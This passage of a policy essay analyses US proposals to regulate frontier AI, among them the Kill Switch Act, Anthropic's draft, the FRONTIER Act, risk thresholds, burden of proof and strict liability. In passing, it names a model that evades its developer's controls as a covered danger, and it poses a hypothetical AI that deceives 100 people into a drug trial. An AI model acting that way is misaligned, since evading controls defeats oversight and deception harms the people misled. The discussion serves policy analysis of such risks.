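Other members of Congress proposed ways to respond after something goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A developer can show that it is able to shut down a model by doing so, which is much easier than showing that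 the model is harmless. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so the requirement could amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models unless it covered only copies under the developer's control.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for harm, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring anyone to certify a model in advance, but a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

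### Is Anthropic setting its own bar?

Anthropic was meanwhile offering lawmakers its own draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises the confidential text, obtained by Politico. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

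Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the company and its frontier models. If they found a danger of this kind, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

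TechSpot mocked the threshold for apparently letting a model cause $999 million in damage and kill 49 people without being considered a problem. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" and reflected a framework the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June.

The numbers closely match those in SB 53, which California's legislature passed in 2025, so they are not good evidence that Anthropic was setting its own standard. New York's legislature originally chose a more lenient threshold of 100 deaths or injuries for the RAISE Act. Testers cannot tell a model that could help kill 49 people from one that could help kill 51, so the exact figure will rarely decide a case. A company that caused a smaller disaster could still face lawsuits and other penalties.

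The list of dangers and the procedure are more open to criticism. As TechSpot describes it, the list includes biological weapons but not chemical, nuclear or radiological ones, which SB 53 covers. A model that helped someone make nerve gas might therefore not be covered. The company could also pay its evaluators, as long as this did not affect their independence. Evaluators who rely on a few large customers may hesitate to give them unfavorable results, even if no payment depends on those results.

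The procedure also puts the burden of proof on the government. If the tests are inconclusive, the government will have trouble persuading a judge, and the company will probably be able to release the model. Anthropic had a clear interest in this arrangement because it lost sales during the June 2026 suspension. But the public also benefits if officials have to produce evidence, since they could otherwise favour one company or punish another for unrelated reasons. A judge is a reasonable check on a decision to keep a hosted model off the market for months. For an open-weight model, the ruling could come too late to matter unless the developer had to delay publication until then.

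In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

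That accusation is plausible for any rule with fixed costs that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. But compulsory delays and blocked training runs would burden the leading developers most, because smaller companies rarely train models strong enough to trigger them. Whether the plan suits Anthropic depends more on where the thresholds are and who applies them than on who proposed it. Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which TechSpot says relies largely on companies policing themselves.

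### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for grading risk. The text is dated 22 July, lists Jay Obernolte as its sponsor, and does not yet have a bill number. It uses almost the same definition of a catastrophe as SB 53, but it also states how much risk is acceptable, which SB 53 does not. A developer's precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

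In its simplest form, the test is

P × L < V

where P is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and V is the expected value of the model's benefits. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model passes as long as P is below

$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 500

A model worth ten times as much could carry ten times the risk, up to 1 in 50. Many people would reject a 1 in 50 chance of a pandemic, however useful the model was. Under American nuclear law, by contrast, a plant must provide adequate protection regardless of its usefulness.

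The test is also weaker than ordinary negligence law in one respect. If P is 1 in 1,000 for the same model, the expected loss is $10 billion, half of the expected benefits. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected losses, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. The model would still pass the FRONTIER test without the safeguard. Regulations under the bill could require more, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

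Nobody has reliable values for P or V, and the bill doesn't specify how to compare lives with money or whether benefits to the company count as much as benefits to the public. A developer that predicts cures for several diseases could justify almost any risk if the verifier believed the prediction.

Independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge this. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one. Smaller developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. A company could therefore pass an audit by following a bad framework, because auditors, unlike verifiers, would not have to assess whether the framework was good enough.

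The verifier would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had warned of the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury that it had caused by wilful misconduct.

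A bad report would not automatically stop a release. The bill would fine developers who obstruct verifiers or fail to respond to them. It would not fine developers for inadequate precautions, but it tells the department to make rules on compulsory corrections. To stop a model, the commerce secretary would have to issue an emergency order based on "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could apparently be years away. That reading would give the secretary much more power than the word "imminent" suggests.

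The emergency procedure addresses several complaints about the June 2026 order. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Neither the president nor any other official could restrict a model on the same ground by other means. But courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company might have to wait weeks to challenge a mistaken order in court.

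An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This is a sensible response to post-training modification, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risks. These requirements are the core of SB 53 and the laws it inspired. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan was controversial mainly for the same reason. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, Trahan argued that the draft "establishes real accountability" for the most powerful systems without smothering innovation. Her argument would be more convincing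 if Congress had first shown that the federal rules worked as well as the state laws they would replace.

The bill might allow a stricter kind of state law. A simple ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one New York dropped, requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, so the bill's literal text does not appear to block it. A court might still decide that Congress intended to block it.

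### How the rules deal with an inconclusive test

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | How certainly | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | That it published its own thresholds and followed them | The public and state officials | No fixed level of safety | Fines |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | That it reduced systemic risks to a level it can justify | European Commission | By its own criteria, with a safety margin | Restriction, recall or fines |
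| Sanders–Casar bill (introduced) | That an advanced system may be deployed and is not superintelligent | New federal department | The department would decide | No approval; prison for breaking the ban |
| Senate draft (stalled in September) | That it took reasonable steps | Commerce secretary, on request | Reasonableness | The government could block the model |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced as of October) | Nothing at first; the government must show the danger | Federal judge | Enough to persuade the judge | The judge could stop the release |
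| FRONTIER Act (text of July) | That benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed verifier | The verifier's professional judgement | Corrections, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |

The differences are clearest for a model like Claude Opus 4. Tests in 2025 were inconclusive about whether it would significantly help someone obtain a biological weapon. Under SB 53, Anthropic could release it after publishing the results, as long as the company followed its own framework. Under the EU's code, Anthropic could release it if safeguards made the risk acceptable by the company's own criteria, though the Commission might disagree. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to persuade a judge with evidence that Anthropic found inconclusive. A FRONTIER verifier would probably have passed the model, given its commercial value and Anthropic's added safeguards. The Sanders bill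 might have kept it off the market, because even modest help with weapons could count as a precursor.

These results all assume that the rule covers the model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both start at 10^26 training operations, and Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than that. A developer could therefore avoid most duties under either by showing its training records, however dangerous the model was. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time, because it lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The EU and the Sanders bill use 10^25 operations, which covers more of today's frontier models but also more models that pose little danger.

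## How much doubt to allow: weighing wrongful release against wrongful refusal

When tests are inconclusive, a regulator can mistakenly let a dangerous model onto the market or keep a harmless one off. With the same evidence, a stricter rule makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

Wrongful release and wrongful refusal harm different people. If a released model helps cause a catastrophe, most victims will probably be people who never used it, and the developer may be able to pay for only a fraction of the damage. If a regulator blocks a harmless model, the developer loses sales, and patients, scientists and security staff lose help they would have had. Those losses are harder to see because nobody can identify, for example, which patients would have received a drug sooner. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to refuse too often, while a developer racing its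 competitors has a reason to release too early.

### The tolerable probability of a catastrophe

The simplest rule, like the FRONTIER Act's test, compares a release's benefits, B, with the probability p of a catastrophe times its cost, L. On average, the release does more good than harm if

B > p × L, which means p < B/L

If B is $2 billion, the highest tolerable probability depends on the loss:

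| Loss | Highest tolerable probability |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20%, or 1 in 5 |
| $1 trillion | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| Unlimited | Zero |

The limit stays above zero for any finite loss. Even a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, gives a limit of 1 in 50,000. Anyone who requires a useful model to have zero probability of hazardous capabilities is therefore treating the loss as infinite.

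Some people treat human extinction as an infinite loss. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. But treating the loss as infinite is a poor guide to whether to release a model, because refusing may also leave a tiny chance of extinction, for example if the model would have helped scientists stop a pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so we can't use expected loss to rank them.

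Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law. A company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many industries apply this principle between two fixed limits. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

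This approach also depends on treating the loss as finite, since any precaution would be justified if it prevented an infinite loss. Its advantage is that it focuses on what else the developer could do, which engineers can often determine without knowing p exactly. Critics call it vague and say it can encourage excessive caution.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p, and estimates of it rely mostly on modelling and expert opinion because there have been few incidents to learn from, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Suppose experts put the probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $10 billion, and the $2 billion model passes easily or fails badly depending on which expert the regulator believes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* concludes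 that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty.

However, refusing to estimate p doesn't avoid the problem. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that any programme to reduce AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is, because otherwise nobody could tell which precautions were worth taking.

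The formula also lets a gain for one group cancel a loss for another group that never agreed to the risk. Regulators can partly correct for this. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Deaths are also hard to weigh against benefits. To decide how much benefit would outweigh one death, maritime regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance.

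Many people also consider one accident that kills 1,000 worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one. A Dutch nuclear rule takes account of this. It limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to

1 ÷ (100,000 × N²)

The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred and 1 in a billion for a thousand. An accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely, but the limit never reaches zero. Regulators disagree widely about the right number. In one survey, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

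Finally, the formula compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, but a regulator can also wait. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, L is $1 trillion and B is $2 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a further test would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and that the delay would cost $200 million.

| In billions of dollars | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
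| Benefits of release | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Benefits lost by blocking a safe model | 0 | −0.1 |
| Expected loss from a catastrophe | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Waiting is better here, even though an immediate release would have done more good than harm. But if the test caught only half of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones, the total would be $0.9 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. The case for delay is strongest for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw later.

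### Who should have to prove what

Suppose experts' estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the limit is 1 in 500. The evidence doesn't show whether the model is safe enough, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the developer has to show that the risk is below the limit, but goes on sale if the regulator has to show that it is above.

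Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would put the burden of proof on developers, as nuclear regulators do. Governments would list the dangers and set a maximum probability for each. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, so even this strict proposal accepts some risk. A real limit would also have to specify whether it applied to one model or the whole industry, since a thousand releases that each carried a 1 in 100,000 risk would together carry a risk of about 1%.

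Wasil and colleagues support their case with the physicist Richard Feynman's remarks on the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had survived damage the designers did not expect. Feynman argued that their survival did not guarantee future safety, because nobody completely understood the damage. The same applies to a series of harmless AI releases if nobody knows why they were harmless.

*Taking control* (2023) goes further and would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had positive evidence of safety. It argues that company policies based on capability tests reverse the burden of proof, since they let developers continue until a danger appears. But it admits that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they learn how, the proposal would in practice ban development above the limit. Someone may think the danger justifies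 a ban, but they need to defend the proposal as one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) has a similar difficulty, because it would require developers to prove safety before they pass set thresholds but doubts that anyone can produce a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it.

There are good reasons to put most of the burden on developers. They profit from the release, have full access to the model and can pay for more tests. They also have a strong incentive to call the risk acceptable once they have seen the results, which is a reason to set clear limits in advance. Koessler and colleagues add that the margin of safety should be larger when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse.

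But governments know more than developers about who is planning attacks and where society is vulnerable. It would be unreasonable to make a company prove how many terrorists might use its model. It would be fairer for the developer to show what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and for the government to estimate the threat.

### The case for a proportionate rule

Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for setting capability thresholds mostly by whether a capability could cause great harm, and not by how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model or society may have prepared its defences. A rule against any possibility of harm would be even more prone to this problem. It would give no weight to the benefits lost when a harmless model stays off the market.

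The formula also needs to allow for what would happen without the release. If p₁ is the probability of a catastrophe with the release and p₀ the probability without it, the release does more good than harm if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 0.3% if the model is released (p₁) and still 0.2% if it is not (p₀), because attackers would use a foreign open-weight model instead. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, refusing the release prevents an expected loss of only $1 billion and gives up $2 billion in benefits. If the model helped defenders enough, for example by finding flaws in old software before criminals did, p₁ could be lower than p₀, and refusing the release would make a catastrophe more likely.

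But every developer can make this argument. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates take competitors' future models into account, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds so that companies aren't under pressure to match the weakest standard. These thresholds would help among companies that accept them, but not against an open-weight model from a country that rejects them.

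A strict limit can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. If a high estimate of risk would block a release, a company can use the uncertainty to produce a low one with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". This incentive is strongest under a zero standard, because a single bad finding would block the release. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate the risk at each stage of an attack.

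### Research on setting thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise between measuring risk directly and relying on capabilities alone. First, someone sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Ideally a regulator does this, because companies don't bear most of the harm. Researchers then trace the ways a model could cause the harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk above the limit. Day-to-day decisions rely mainly on those capabilities, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates.

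They would not let a risk estimate settle a decision by itself. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. The period the limit covers matters too. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle but would miss the harm from a biological weapon, which an attacker might need several years to develop.

Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found that most thresholds were qualitative or based on capabilities, and too imprecise for consistent enforcement.

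Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify the danger from cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would have occurred without AI. They adjust the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and potentially more than 1 for open weights.

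Their central estimates imply that a public release of a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year in damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They call the inputs illustrative, and the calculation doesn't show that any existing system for vetting customers achieves such a reduction. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

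Their proposed alarm for cyberattacks doesn't depend on these estimates. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while earlier models never succeeded. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the alarm, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the kind of interval they chose, any success meets this requirement, so one lucky run would still trigger the alarm. That matters less for an alarm that leads to closer scrutiny than for a ban.

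Better calculations won't settle how much risk is acceptable. *CENTRY* (2026) offers a way to track an AI system's risk against a budget, but the budget and the size of the possible losses have to come from outside the method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers can't decide how much risk is acceptable and that companies shouldn't decide it for themselves. It calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and says no major jurisdiction has turned such deliberation into a decision.

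### Strict liability: paying for harm without proving fault

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would make strict liability the main tool of AI regulation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already fall under strict liability. American courts apply it to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone is careful.

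Under strict liability, a developer doesn't have to prove before release that its model lacks a hazardous capability, but it pays if it wrongly judges the model safe. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) objected that the bill's exemption protected developers who reasonably but wrongly concluded that their models were safe. Strict liability would make those developers pay too. It would also reward them for inventing better precautions, whereas a developer that only has to take reasonable care can stop at established practice.

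Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That would be true if developers received all the benefits. Suppose a model would bring society $2 billion in benefits, including $500 million for its developer, and cause $1 billion in expected damage. Releasing it would be worthwhile for society, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would cancel the release. To address this, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly, which is reasonable in principle but requires the government to identify them.

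### When the damage exceeds what anyone can pay

The main weakness of liability is that companies can go bankrupt. A company that can't pay for all the damage it causes has little reason to worry about the part it can't pay, as *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance and expects to earn $2 billion from a release. Thinking only of money, it would accept a catastrophe probability of up to

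$2 billion ÷ $20 billion = 10%

For a $1 trillion catastrophe, society's limit on the same benefits is 0.2%, fifty times lower.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times as much. Existing policies also generally exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the disasters that AI laws are meant to prevent.

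Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that the industry's main problem is companies' inability to pay for accidents. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have survived a $20 billion bill in mid-2025, although several start-ups probably couldn't. He thinks competition and overconfidence distort decisions at least as much as inability to pay does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He may be right about their motives. But he chose $20 billion because insurers might cover that much, and a company that could survive that bill might not survive a disaster costing trillions.

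Weil's solution is to charge developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If the jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, and the company would pay for risking a catastrophe that never happened.

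American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they hesitate to award many times the actual harm, which in this example would be 200 times. The jury would also have to estimate p, though Weil notes that, unlike a regulator deciding before release, it would know how the system had failed. A harder problem is that there may be no near miss. If developers expect one only half the time, the award would have to be $4 billion to deter them equally. Weil acknowledges that the method doesn't work if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

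He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy its model. This brings back much of the original problem, because the developer has to persuade an insurer that the model is safe enough. If no insurer can estimate the risk, the requirement could amount to a ban. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and many others unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all.

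Other proposals spread the largest losses more widely. One, described on Oxford Law Blogs, would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible company couldn't pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fees would affect developers' decisions before any disaster, but they would again depend on an uncertain estimate of p.

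Liability also covers only some of the harm a release can cause. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a company responsible if terrorists modified its open-weight model to build a biological weapon. But if the model helped foreign competitors catch up, and the resulting race led another company to release something dangerous, he thinks no court could plausibly blame the first company. He therefore accepts that open-weight releases may need direct regulation as well.
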